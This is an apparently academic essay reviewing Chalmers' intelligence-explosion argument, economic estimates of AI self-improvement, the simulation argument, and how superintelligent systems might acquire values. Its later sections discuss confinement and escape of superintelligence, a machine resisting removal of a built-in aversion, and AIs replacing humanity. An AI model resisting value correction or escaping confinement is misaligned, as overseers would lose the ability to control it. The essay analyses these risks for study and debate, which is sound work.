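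Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes two objections to this example. First, it covers a single, favourable moment in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that small differences between designers sometimes lead to large differences in what they design, and still doubt that this will continue through a long chain of machines. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed nothing comparable. If the example is only about design ability, it isn't obvious that Turing's advantage was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything.

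The point about Turing's machines seems to me to defeat the example. The induction needs each product to be a better designer than its creator, and an early computer was a far worse designer than the people who created it. Without the example, the defence rests on little more than the expectation that 10% will lead to more than 10%, which restates the thesis in a stronger form.

Chalmers answers a different worry, that machines might get stuck, with "hill-leaping", the jump to a quite different design that he also used in answering McDermott. He adds that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, so there are many paths through it, though he allows that some regions may be out of reach by any route. This makes a dead end less likely but leaves open whether the leaps would get shorter.

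Chalmers's fallback is a large, fast population of AI+ systems, which could do much of what a superintelligence would do even if the thesis failed. He doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so this gives up the thesis but keeps many of its consequences. The fallback looks stronger now than it did in 2012. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a million researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some problems can't be split into a million parts.

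### The teaching explosion

Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in the audience suggested to him at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Since teachers also train other teachers, a superteacher's pupils would be even better teachers, and their pupils better again. By Good's reasoning, a "teaching explosion" must follow and leave today's education far behind.

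He thinks the parody is worth studying but may go wrong in two places. First, we know how to train ordinary teachers, but it isn't obvious that more of the same training would produce a superteacher. Second, if one teacher is 10% better than another, her pupils won't necessarily be 10% better at teaching than the other's pupils. Such proportional gains arguably don't occur even with ordinary teachers, and with extraordinary ones the brain's limited capacity may make diminishing returns inevitable. A defender of the original argument can reply that designing AI is different.

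The arguments for a teaching explosion and an intelligence explosion have the same form. Both start from an activity that includes producing people or machines who are good at it, and both conclude that there will be an explosion. Since we don't believe in the teaching explosion, the form alone can't support the intelligence explosion. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs evidence about take-off and proportionality.

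The analogy with teaching breaks down because every pupil starts with roughly the same kind of brain and has to learn everything again, while a new machine can start with all its predecessor's knowledge and have more memory or a different design. So self-improvement resembles teaching more when less of the system can change. The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues evolved could rewrite their own tools but not their underlying language model, so they are closer to the teachers than to Good's machines.

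Education did improve greatly on its earlier results, over a much longer time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions writing, printing and digital networks as ways of preserving and sharing knowledge that reduce what each person has to redo. These helped pupils without requiring each generation of teachers to be better than the last.

### What the commentators said about it

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thinks the success of his arguments may depend largely on it and on the structure of intelligence space. No commentary is devoted to the thesis, but three come closer to it than he suggests.

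If the thesis were false, we would expect something like McDermott's series of ever smaller improvements. In the same passage of the reply, Chalmers identifies this series with the diminishing returns he had discussed in the target article. According to Awret, McDermott also argued that hardware breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable, so engineers have no smooth path to follow. That claim is about the structure of the space of computers rather than the space of minds. McDermott's commentary is only six pages long, so he had little room to develop either point.

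Awret also reports that Aleksander thought increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity. If so, Aleksander denied the thesis almost word for word. Chalmers doesn't mention this in his reply, which answers only Aleksander's claims that human-level AI is far off and that designers would need complete self-knowledge. Awret wrote before Aleksander's commentary appeared in the second issue, and Awret's introduction has other mistakes, so he may have been describing a draft or putting the point in Chalmers' vocabulary. Awret adds that McCorduck, like McDermott, considered structural obstacles to an explosion more likely than a lack of motivation, and diminishing returns are one such obstacle.

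None of the three, as Chalmers and Awret describe them, gives evidence about how fast the returns would fall. Chalmers' complaint about this is fair, and it applies equally to him.

### Yudkowsky and Thorstad

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what returns a system gets from reinvesting its mental work in making better minds, and he looked for evidence in history. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from earlier hominids to *Homo erectus*. He took this as a sign that returns were not falling steeply. His example covers a series of steps, whereas Turing's covers only one. But natural selection produced these brains, and it did not become a better designer as they grew, so the example shows how hard the steps were, not how much better a smarter designer would do.

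Thorstad gives five reasons to expect that growth in machine intelligence would slow down:

- **Burden of proof.** Sustained growth on this scale is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. A famous model of 1960 projected an infinite world population by 2026.
- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation, it produced less than one.
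- **Bottlenecks.** If a computation spends a tenth of its time on something that nobody can speed up, the whole can never run more than ten times faster.
- **Physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- **Weak returns to computing power.** Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks.

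Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Chalmers, whose claims are more modest than those of other advocates. Thorstad says that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so that rate would be fast enough for his claim.

The evidence from chess and Go depends on the scale used to measure skill. Players' ratings are already logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad could reply that these odds don't measure intelligence either. That seems right, so the chess record can't settle the matter for either side.

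Thorstad's most serious argument is that new ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. He says replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the remaining ideas would still be hard to find. He thinks even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement, which the table of shrinking gains is meant to illustrate.

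Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of the 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the published version. The later wording fits the argument better. Falling research productivity is a reason to expect gains to shrink, but without a rate of decline we can't tell whether they would shrink too fast.

### Returns to software research

The fishing comparison leaves out that, in Good's argument, the catch turns into more fishermen. When software becomes more efficient, the same computers can run more AI researchers. Research can then speed up even as it gets harder, as long as the number of researchers grows quickly enough. Something like this has already happened with computer chips. Thorstad himself reports that research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while chips kept improving at the same pace, because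 companies put in far more labour and money. However, the extra labour didn't come from the chips themselves.

Economists describe the balance with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research effort. When *r* is below 1, each doubling of effort brings less than a doubling of efficiency, and progress fades. When *r* is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and when it is above 1, progress accelerates. This is close to the proportionality thesis with software efficiency in place of intelligence. Unlike intelligence, software efficiency has an agreed scale, which is the amount by which the computing needed for a given result has fallen.

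*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimate of about 1.25, which Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence from Erdil and colleagues as inconclusive but strong enough that people should prepare for accelerating growth.

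These figures seem to conflict with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which cites the same research, Erdil and colleagues' study and Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, as evidence that past software progress did not sustain its own acceleration. Both readings can be right, because people did the research in the past and better software didn't create more people. An *r* above 1 predicts acceleration only once AI does the research.

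An *r* above 1 also doesn't determine how fast progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate that at these levels, with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The default figures in *GATE* lead to a much slower acceleration. They combine an *r* of 1.25 with the assumption that doubling the number of researchers working at once speeds up discovery by only about 32%. If research effort then rose in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would speed up progress by about 6%. Starting from the model's initial growth of 70% a year, and leaving aside any jump when the AI researchers first arrive, progress would take about 16 years to become ten times faster. Both cases fit Chalmers' "within decades", but they leave very different amounts of time to prepare.

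All these estimates of *r* come from the record of human researchers, whose access to computers was growing at the same time, so they rest on the assumption that the researchers were responsible for the progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion. They also accept that hard-to-automate tasks, scarce data and training runs lasting three months or more could slow progress. The estimates are evidence about a claim related to the proportionality thesis, and that claim concerns conditions that don't yet exist.

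### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it now works, with people and AI doing the research together. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, computers or other outside inputs. Whether this happens depends on three links:

1. More research effort makes AI software more efficient. In recent years both have roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.
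2. More efficient software makes AI more capable. Capability here means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.
3. More capable AI increases the effective research effort.

For the loop to sustain itself, the seven points gained from tripling efficiency would have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over roughly that period, the speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported from using AI rose from no clear gain to about fourfold. That is 9% per point, so seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of the required 3.

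Multiplying the three links gives about 0.56, and a self-sustaining loop needs more than 1. In Chalmers' terms, a 10% gain would produce a further gain of a little under 6%. Most of the growth since 2025 would then have come from hiring more people and buying more computers. The scale used to measure capability doesn't affect this result, because it cancels out over the full loop from efficiency back to efficiency. This is an advance on Chalmers' formulation, where the result depends on the scale.

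The figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, since engineers were reporting on themselves. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But 9% is an average over a period when the value of a point was probably rising, so the latest point may be worth considerably more. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

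Even a result above 1 wouldn't show that the thesis holds all the way to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its software that it is good at improving and is then held back by the rest. Software that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can be made at most twice as efficient. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, since one measurement of the loop is also a single point on a curve. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, probably in tasks where answers are easy to check, and Chalmers would call this a correlation obstacle.

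### Shares of the work and a direct test

In figures published by Anthropic, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reported that in March 2026 AI was doing 1% of its research and development with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August this share had reached 26%. In September it noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the research figure.

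These numbers measure how much of the work AI does, so they don't test the thesis, which is about how much better each system is because the last one was better. A company could hand all of its research to AI and still see successive gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that increasing AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained improvement. The numbers are still relevant because the estimates of *r* apply only once AI does nearly all the research, and Anthropic's numbers are some evidence of how soon that might be.

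Rising test scores and time horizons have a similar defect as evidence. They reflect contributions from more people and far more computing power as well as from better AI, so they could follow a smooth exponential curve even if each gain in AI ability led to a further gain only half as large.

*From Grind to Grasp* comes closer to what a test would need. It defines a "recursive gain" as occurring when a system helps to build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or for which the same resources produce a bigger improvement. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. The run in which Zhang and colleagues kept the original agent as the only designer is a partial test, since progress tapered off without better designers. But it shows only the direction of the effect, not whether a 10% better agent produced a 10%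 better successor, and one series of coding agents built on one fixed language model is a small sample.

Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much more research people do with a more capable model. A company could, for instance, give some teams its newest system and others the previous one, with equal staff and computers, and compare their progress. Repeating this for four or five generations of models would produce the kind of series that Chalmers and McDermott were arguing about.

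## Whether we may already live in a simulation

If smarter machines go on designing smarter successors, a superintelligent civilisation could easily simulate worlds with people in them. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Barry Dainton both asked whether we live in one of those worlds, building on an argument from Bostrom's 2003 paper "Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?". If we do, an intelligence explosion has probably already happened outside our world.

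### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom estimated that simulating the brains of everyone who has ever lived, throughout their lives, would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. He calls this an ancestor simulation. He thought a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, enough to run an ancestor simulation in a millionth of a second.

Suppose a fraction *a* of civilisations at our stage survive to build such computers, a fraction *b* of those want to run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs *N* of them on average. If every simulation contains about as many people as the history it copies, the share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

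*abN* / (*abN* + 1)

where the 1 stands for the original history. If only one civilisation in a thousand gets that far, and only one in a thousand of those is interested, but each interested one runs a billion simulations, then *abN* is 1,000 and 99.9% of people like us live in simulations. Because *N* could be enormous, the share is close to 100% unless *a* or *b* is practically zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

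- Almost no civilisation at our stage survives to build such computers.
- Almost no civilisation that builds them wants to run ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom argues that anyone who accepts the last statement should conclude that they almost certainly live in a simulation, because nothing in our experience shows that we are exceptions. But he doesn't claim to know which statement is true. In *The simulation argument*, a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, he wrote that we are probably not in a simulation. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the chance that we are in one at roughly 20%.

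In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom responds to the objection that the argument undermines its own evidence, since everything we know about computers could be false if we live in a simulation. He considers two cases. If we do live in a simulation, the world outside must permit simulations and contain at least one. If we don't, our evidence about computers is sound and the original reasoning still holds.

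### Prinz's dilemma

Prinz (2012) complained, in "Singularity and Inevitable Doom", that Chalmers' argument proves both too much and too little. Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, and a civilisation that can emulate brains can also fill a simulated world with people. As Chalmers and Awret describe it, Prinz's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings will probably create far more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones.
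2. So we probably live in a simulation, and the singularity has already happened in our makers' world.
3. Our makers will probably destroy us before we create AI++ and become a threat to them.
4. If we don't live in a simulation, the singularity probably won't happen, and disease, environmental destruction or weapons may finish us off first.
5. So we are doomed either way.

Besides a singularity, the opening step requires that superintelligent beings want to simulate people and that the simulated people be conscious, since we are. Chalmers' argument doesn't establish either point, because he defines intelligence by behaviour. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, argues that the usual reasons for thinking that minds can run on any material are not good ones. One such reason is Chalmers' point that a perfect simulation of his brain and body would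 behave exactly as he does.

If minds need biological brains, we could still be living brains that receive false experiences from a computer, as in the film *The Matrix*. But we couldn't be "pure" sims, whose brains are also simulated. The enormous numbers of simulated people in Bostrom's argument depend on pure sims, because growing a biological brain for each person would take far more resources. Chalmers can't easily use this objection against Prinz, since Chalmers thinks brain emulations would probably be conscious.

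The step from "we don't live in a simulation" to "the singularity probably won't happen" is weak too. Suppose we start by treating three possibilities as equally likely: civilisations like ours never produce superintelligence, they produce it and it doesn't simulate people, or they produce it and it simulates a thousand people for every unsimulated one. The chance of superintelligence is then two thirds. Learning that we aren't simulated would almost rule out the third possibility but wouldn't help us choose between the other two, so the chance of superintelligence would fall only to about one half.

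That calculation uses the self-sampling assumption, under which we should be surprised to find ourselves among the few unsimulated people. Under the self-indication assumption, the chance stays at two thirds, because the number of simulated people in the possibility with many of them raises its probability as much as our not being among them lowers it.

Awret reports that Prinz, after arguing that we are doomed, adds that we have nothing to worry about. Prinz's view of personal survival probably explains this. According to Chalmers, Prinz appears to hold a version of the view that there are no deep facts about whether someone survives from one day to the next, and so no special reason to care about one's own future. On this view, it would be irrational to dread dying when the makers end the simulation. But Susan Blackmore, who holds a similar view, points out that we can still reasonably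 want our projects to succeed, and the end of the world would end those too.

### Whether the makers would switch us off

Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but doubts that our makers would destroy us. He expects superintelligent beings to do science by running millions of simulated universes at once, leaving them "to run overnight, as it were", and gathering statistics at the end. Most simulations would therefore run unobserved. A simulated superintelligence is dangerous to its makers if it can influence the world outside, for example by persuading an observer to help it escape. Chalmers thinks this danger is greatest in simulations that somebody observes, and that the makers may well be able to keep the others from influencing the outside world.

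The claim that most simulations are unobserved doesn't require most makers to leave theirs unobserved. Suppose 99 makers each run one simulation and watch it closely, while one maker runs a million and looks only at the totals. Then 99.99% of the simulations are unobserved. Makers who want statistics have a reason to run a great many simulations, while those who want to watch can follow only a few.

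But an unobserved simulation isn't necessarily safe. A program left running overnight usually stops by morning. A maker who wants to know how often civilisations reach superintelligence could end each run as soon as it produced an answer. The simplest way to prevent leaks might be a rule that automatically stops any world on the verge of AI++. Our world would then end as Prinz predicts, without anybody having observed it.

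Simulators might also stop a simulation because it needs too much computing power. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that this might be true of simulating even one technologically mature civilisation, in which case we should expect our makers to end our world when we were about to become one. Simulations within simulations would need still more computing power. Harris calls the unsimulated world level 0, the simulations that its inhabitants create level 1, the simulations that *their* inhabitants create level 2, and so on. The computers at level 0 ultimately have to run all of them.

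If we live in a simulation, Chalmers' reply makes it likely that nobody is watching us, but not that our world will continue, which depends on its makers' aims and resources. Bostrom's answer about evidence suggests we could know little about either, since he says we could infer from inside only that the outside world permits simulations and contains at least one. This uncertainty weakens Prinz's argument more than Chalmers', because Prinz needs shutdown to be probable, while Chalmers needs only to show that Prinz hasn't established this.

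In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene argues that people deciding whether to create simulation technology must take into account the risk that it would lead our simulators to end our universe. He notes that in 2002 Bostrom ranked the shutdown of our simulation as the third most probable cause of human extinction. If enough people feared a shutdown, they might decide not to build superintelligence, which Chalmers would count as a motivational defeater.

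Shutdown by our makers would be a defeater. Chalmers says he is "happy enough" with the conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters, so Prinz could be right without refuting the numbered argument. But if makers always stopped a world just before it reached superintelligence, no simulated world would be free of defeaters. The argument would still be sound, but it would be useless as a forecast for anyone living in a simulation. Chalmers therefore needs his reply about unobserved simulations more than he suggests.

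### Dainton on two kinds of doubt

In *On singularities and simulations*, Dainton (2012) gave his own version of Bostrom's argument. According to Awret, Dainton concluded that we are more likely than it might seem to be uploaded inhabitants of a virtual world already. Dainton also distinguished simulation scepticism from Cartesian scepticism, in which Descartes imagined a powerful demon that deceived him about everything outside his mind.

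Nobody has evidence for Descartes's demon, and the doubt arises only because he can't rule it out. Doubt about living in a simulation starts from evidence about what computers can do, so it can become stronger or weaker as we learn more. If scientists discovered that no computer could run a conscious mind, Bostrom's argument would fail, but the demon would be as hard to rule out as before.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers also takes a probabilistic approach to the simulation hypothesis, arguing that we probably live in a simulation unless there is a "sim blocker", something that keeps simulated people like us from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones. As with the defeaters he used in 2010, an opponent has to name the obstacle. For example, civilisations might destroy themselves first or choose not to run simulations, or simulated brains might not be conscious. Unsimulated beings with experiences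 like ours, including later humans and robots, might also outnumber the simulated ones. He no longer relies on ancestor simulations, because simulated people need not be copies of anyone's ancestors.

Harris reports that Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at roughly 25%. This is hard to reconcile with his sympathy for the self-indication assumption. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by a million to one, and otherwise there are no simulated people. On the self-sampling assumption, our chance of being simulated is about 0.1%. On the self-indication assumption it is 99.9%, because the unlikely case contains so many more people. Someone who fully accepted the self-indication assumption could stay at 25% only by treating worlds with vast numbers of simulated people as almost impossible.

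### Whether a simulated world has real space

In "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2005), Chalmers argued that tables and chairs would still exist if we lived in a simulation. We would be wrong only about what they ultimately consist of, which would be computations in our makers' world. Similarly, people who learned that tables consist of atoms, and that atoms are mostly empty space, didn't conclude that there are no tables. On this view, the simulation hypothesis isn't a sceptical hypothesis. Chalmers defends the same position in *Reality+*.

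Dainton objected that a computation doesn't have the right structure to produce a properly spatial universe. Two simulated chairs may stand side by side while the computer stores the data for one in London and the other in Sydney. The data for a mountain a hundred miles from both chairs may be stored in the memory cell next to one chair's data. Dainton thinks a simulated world has a true space only if the processes underneath it have the right spatial arrangement. Otherwise, nothing in the simulated world is really beside anything else, and the simulation hypothesis is a sceptical one after all.

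Dainton's view has an odd consequence. If engineers moved the data around until its layout in the computer matched the layout of the simulated world, the inhabitants would notice nothing, but their world would gain a real space and perhaps real chairs. Dainton could accept this, because his claim is about what space is, not what anyone can detect.

Chalmers considers this the best way to resist his argument. He agrees that we may have a concept of space that requires special, basic spatial relations, which a simulation might lack. He calls this "Edenic" space, after the Garden of Eden, his name for the world as our experience presents it. But he doubts that our world has Edenic space, even if nobody is simulating it.

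He compares this with colour. An apple looks as if a simple quality of redness covers its surface, but physicists find only a surface that reflects some wavelengths of light more than others. We still take apples to be coloured, and we identify redness with whatever plays the relevant role, such as producing our experience of red.

Chalmers says the same about space. According to relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about the length of a ruler and whether two distant events happen at the same time. In quantum mechanics, on the usual interpretations, a particle generally has no definite position until somebody measures it. Yet we don't conclude that space doesn't exist. Chalmers thinks we identify space with whatever plays the role of space in our theories and in producing our experience. In a simulation, relations within the computation would play that role, so the simulated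 world would have space.

Relativity gives this argument less support than Chalmers suggests. Although observers disagree about distances and times, they agree about the spacetime interval, which combines the two. A defender of Dainton could say that physicists have corrected our idea of basic spatial relations without showing that there are none, whereas a computer's memory contains no such relations between simulated chairs.

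Chalmers' better evidence comes from the more speculative theories he mentions, on which space depends on something more fundamental. If one of these theories were correct and the deeper level were not spatial, our world would be in the same position as a simulated one. Dainton would then have to say that the kitchen table isn't really beside the chairs, whether or not anybody is simulating them.

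## Whether superintelligent systems would share our values, and how to shape them

If people build superintelligent machines (AI++), what happens afterward may depend largely on what those machines value, much as our future would depend on what the makers of a simulation want if we live in one. Chalmers uses "values" broadly, to include goals, desires and preferences, and admits that AI++ might be too foreign for the word to apply.

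Chalmers distinguishes how good an intelligence explosion would be for oneself and the people one cares about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint, without trying to settle whether it would be good in either sense. The two can conflict. If machines replaced humanity, that would be bad for us, but someone who thinks a life's value depends on its intelligence and complexity could argue that it would be good from a neutral standpoint.

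### Hume and Kant

Most writers on AI assume that a system with any level of intelligence and rationality could have any values. Chalmers calls this the Humean view, after David Hume, who held it. On this view, a superintelligent machine might devote itself to curing diseases or to counting blades of grass. If Hume was right, machines won't acquire good values just by becoming more intelligent, so their builders have to put those values in and make sure that they survive in every later generation of machines.

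On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others. If more intelligent systems are also more rational, a sufficiently intelligent one might reject the values its makers gave it as irrational. People would then find it harder to control machines' values, but those values might be better. Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If that is true, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would lead to a "morality explosion". Chalmers says we could presumably expect the resulting supermoral and superintelligent systems to be benign.

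His own distinction makes that less certain. A supermoral machine would presumably care about what is good from a neutral standpoint, and he accepts that there is a case for replacing us on those grounds. Most moral theories forbid killing people to make room for something better, but nobody can be sure that the correct one does.

Chalmers leans towards Hume. He gives no positive argument for the Humean view, but he points out ways that intelligence might fail to lead to morality. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be brilliant without it. Or intelligence might affect values without making them more moral. The distinction between intelligence and rationality seems especially important for the machines in his argument, because he defines intelligence by behaviour. A machine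 that designs excellent weapons and successors would count as superintelligent whether or not it was rational in Kant's sense.

Chalmers also questions the Humean picture of how minds work, in which a system's goals are separate from its reasoning about the facts and about how to achieve those goals. He accepts that such systems are possible, at least in limited forms, but doesn't find it obvious that all AIs will be like this, that people are, or that it is an effective way to build AI. People seem to change what they want by thinking. For example, someone who learns how farmers keep pigs may stop wanting bacon. Her behaviour fits both a Humean account, in which she always disliked suffering and has learned a new fact, and a Kantian one, in which she has discovered a reason to care.

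Bostrom later called a version of the Humean view the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Superintelligence 9*, from an online reading group on his 2014 book, discusses the objection that true moral beliefs motivate anyone who has them, so a machine clever enough to discover the moral truth would act on it, whatever its original goals. One of Bostrom's replies is that a superintelligence might have nothing that works like beliefs and desires. Chalmers uses a similar thought about unfamiliar minds to question the Humean picture, whereas Bostrom uses it to defend the Humean conclusion.

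### Whether Schmidhuber and Tipler were Kantians

Awret finds a Kantian element in two of the commentaries. He notes that Schmidhuber's Gödel machines can rewrite their own values, and he sees this as connecting morality with rationality, even if the machines eventually decide to get rid of us.

This seems to be a misreading. A Gödel machine changes its goal only after proving that the change would serve its present goal. Suppose its goal is to earn money for its owner. It could switch to pleasing customers if it proved that this would earn more, but not because it concluded that money isn't worth wanting. The first goal determines which later goals it can adopt, as a Humean would expect. In his commentary, Schmidhuber predicted that once somebody published a practical recipe for such machines, users would give them all sorts of goals, and competition for resources would determine which goals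 lasted. He thought attempts to ensure that all AIs were provably friendly were doomed.

A machine's goals could also depend on its intelligence for reasons unrelated to morality. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a machine with human-like general intelligence might change its goals to get better treatment from others who can partly see them. For example, a machine that values keeping promises for their own sake is a safer business partner than one that keeps them only when doing so benefits it. Under strong competition, such machines might end up with nearly the same goals. But a machine could also gain from goals that make its threats believable, so agreement among such machines wouldn't show that they had discovered the moral truth.

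Tipler is much closer to Kant. He claims that there is an ethical system "built into science and rationality itself", and calls the distinction between values and facts nonsense. He points out that a passage by the physicist Richard Feynman describing how science works is full of moral imperatives. According to Awret, the main one is honesty. AI+ has to be honest to do good science, and an intelligence explosion depends on good science.

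Commenters on lukeprog's post were unconvinced by Tipler's article. One remarked that rational people look both ways before crossing a street, but nobody would make that a universal moral law that future AIs must obey. The same commenter also noted that humans kill each other. Tipler could answer that killers aren't fully rational, but then our safety would depend on nobody building an irrational AI.

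The Manhattan Project physicists had to be honest with each other about their results, yet the bombs they built killed more than 100,000 people. So the honesty that science needs doesn't seem to be enough to protect us. Tipler also says that the ethical system would stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so", which is odd if ethics is part of rationality, because a fully rational AI wouldn't wish to.

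### Chalmers' strategies

Chalmers' first choice is human-based AI, meaning emulated or enhanced human brains. These systems would start with our basic values, including the bad ones, but at least we understand those. He expects some differences to develop. An emulation that values its own survival, as people do, may come to care more about emulations than about biological humans. Builders might also run many copies of one person, or alter an emulation's values after setting it up. He is unsure whether this path is morally better than creating an objectively better species.

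He also thought that other kinds of AI research might succeed first and that trying to stop them was unrealistic. He suggested that AI that isn't human-based should value human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and things like scientific progress, peace and justice. There are two ways to give it these values, and each has a danger. A machine that values the fulfilment of whatever we want might change our wants to ones that are easier to fulfil, while one that values the same things we do might compete with us for them.

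Leaving a value out of an AI system can be as bad as including a harmful one. Chalmers says that if a powerful machine valued scientific progress but was neutral about people, we couldn't expect to survive in the long run. Even if it valued all conscious life, our chances would be unclear, since it might prefer to use our resources for other conscious beings. Hanson, by contrast, thought it mattered more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values.

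How builders could give an AI values depends on how they produce it. If they program it directly, they can write a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes by how good they are. With machine learning or artificial evolution, they control only the starting point, the algorithm and the process. They can reward or select the behaviour they want and hope that it reflects values that will lead to good behaviour in new situations. Chalmers finds evolution especially worrying, because systems that evolved to reproduce themselves have little reason to defer to another species.

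Awret reports that McCorduck doubted simple constraints on an AI's values could work at all, because human values are too varied. Two people can agree that a machine should value justice while one means equal shares and the other means that people should get what they have earned. Her objection is weaker against a minimal value such as human survival, which almost everyone shares. But a machine with only that value would be neutral about everything else we care about, which Chalmers had warned against. Human-based AI has the same difficulty, because an emulation has one person's values and somebody has to choose the person.

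Even if the first machine has good values, its successors might not. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful new system immediately, leaving no time to get its values right. Changes meant to improve a system could also have side effects on its values. To illustrate with invented odds, if each generation had a 99% chance of passing its values on intact, the values would have a 61% chance of surviving the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence. Raising that chance to 99% would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 4,900 per handover. In practice, later generations should be better at preserving values, if they still aim to, so the early handovers are probably the riskiest.

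Provably friendly AI would remove this risk. Yudkowsky and others proposed building systems that people could prove would always have benign values, as would any systems those systems created, and so on. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first AI or AI++ to come from such a heavily constrained approach, particularly as financial, intellectual and military competition would push developers to ignore constraints. He treated it as an ideal, and thought that without a proof we should try as hard as we can to make the first generation of AI+ share our values, then let those systems work out how to pass them on. A proof would also cover only the values that people had been able to state, so it wouldn't address McCorduck's point.

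Chalmers also suggested a "cautious intelligence explosion". Builders would give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. People could then study them and decide whether to go on to the next generation, which would have the same aversion. He says this is very far from foolproof but might improve the chances of a good outcome.

The plan would probably gain some time, but it has a drawback he doesn't discuss. If people decide to continue, they must either design the next generation without the machines, which would be the cleverest designers available, or persuade the machines to do something they strongly dislike. People could remove the aversion, but the machines would have reason to resist that too. And if Kant was right, a clever enough machine might conclude on its own that the aversion was irrational.

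Chalmers also suggested confining early systems until people have good reason to think they are benign, though he thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. According to Chalmers, Yampolskiy held that people should never release an AI, even one that seemed benign.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, also wanted to slow the process down, but by using a machine to stop everyone else. His commentary, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents this as one plausible form of Chalmers' motivational defeaters. People would deliberately build a machine to prevent an intelligence explosion, either forever or until they understood how to have a good one.

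The nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include:

- not changing its goals, and not changing its own intelligence quickly
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing
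- preventing technologies that would threaten its other work
- not doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
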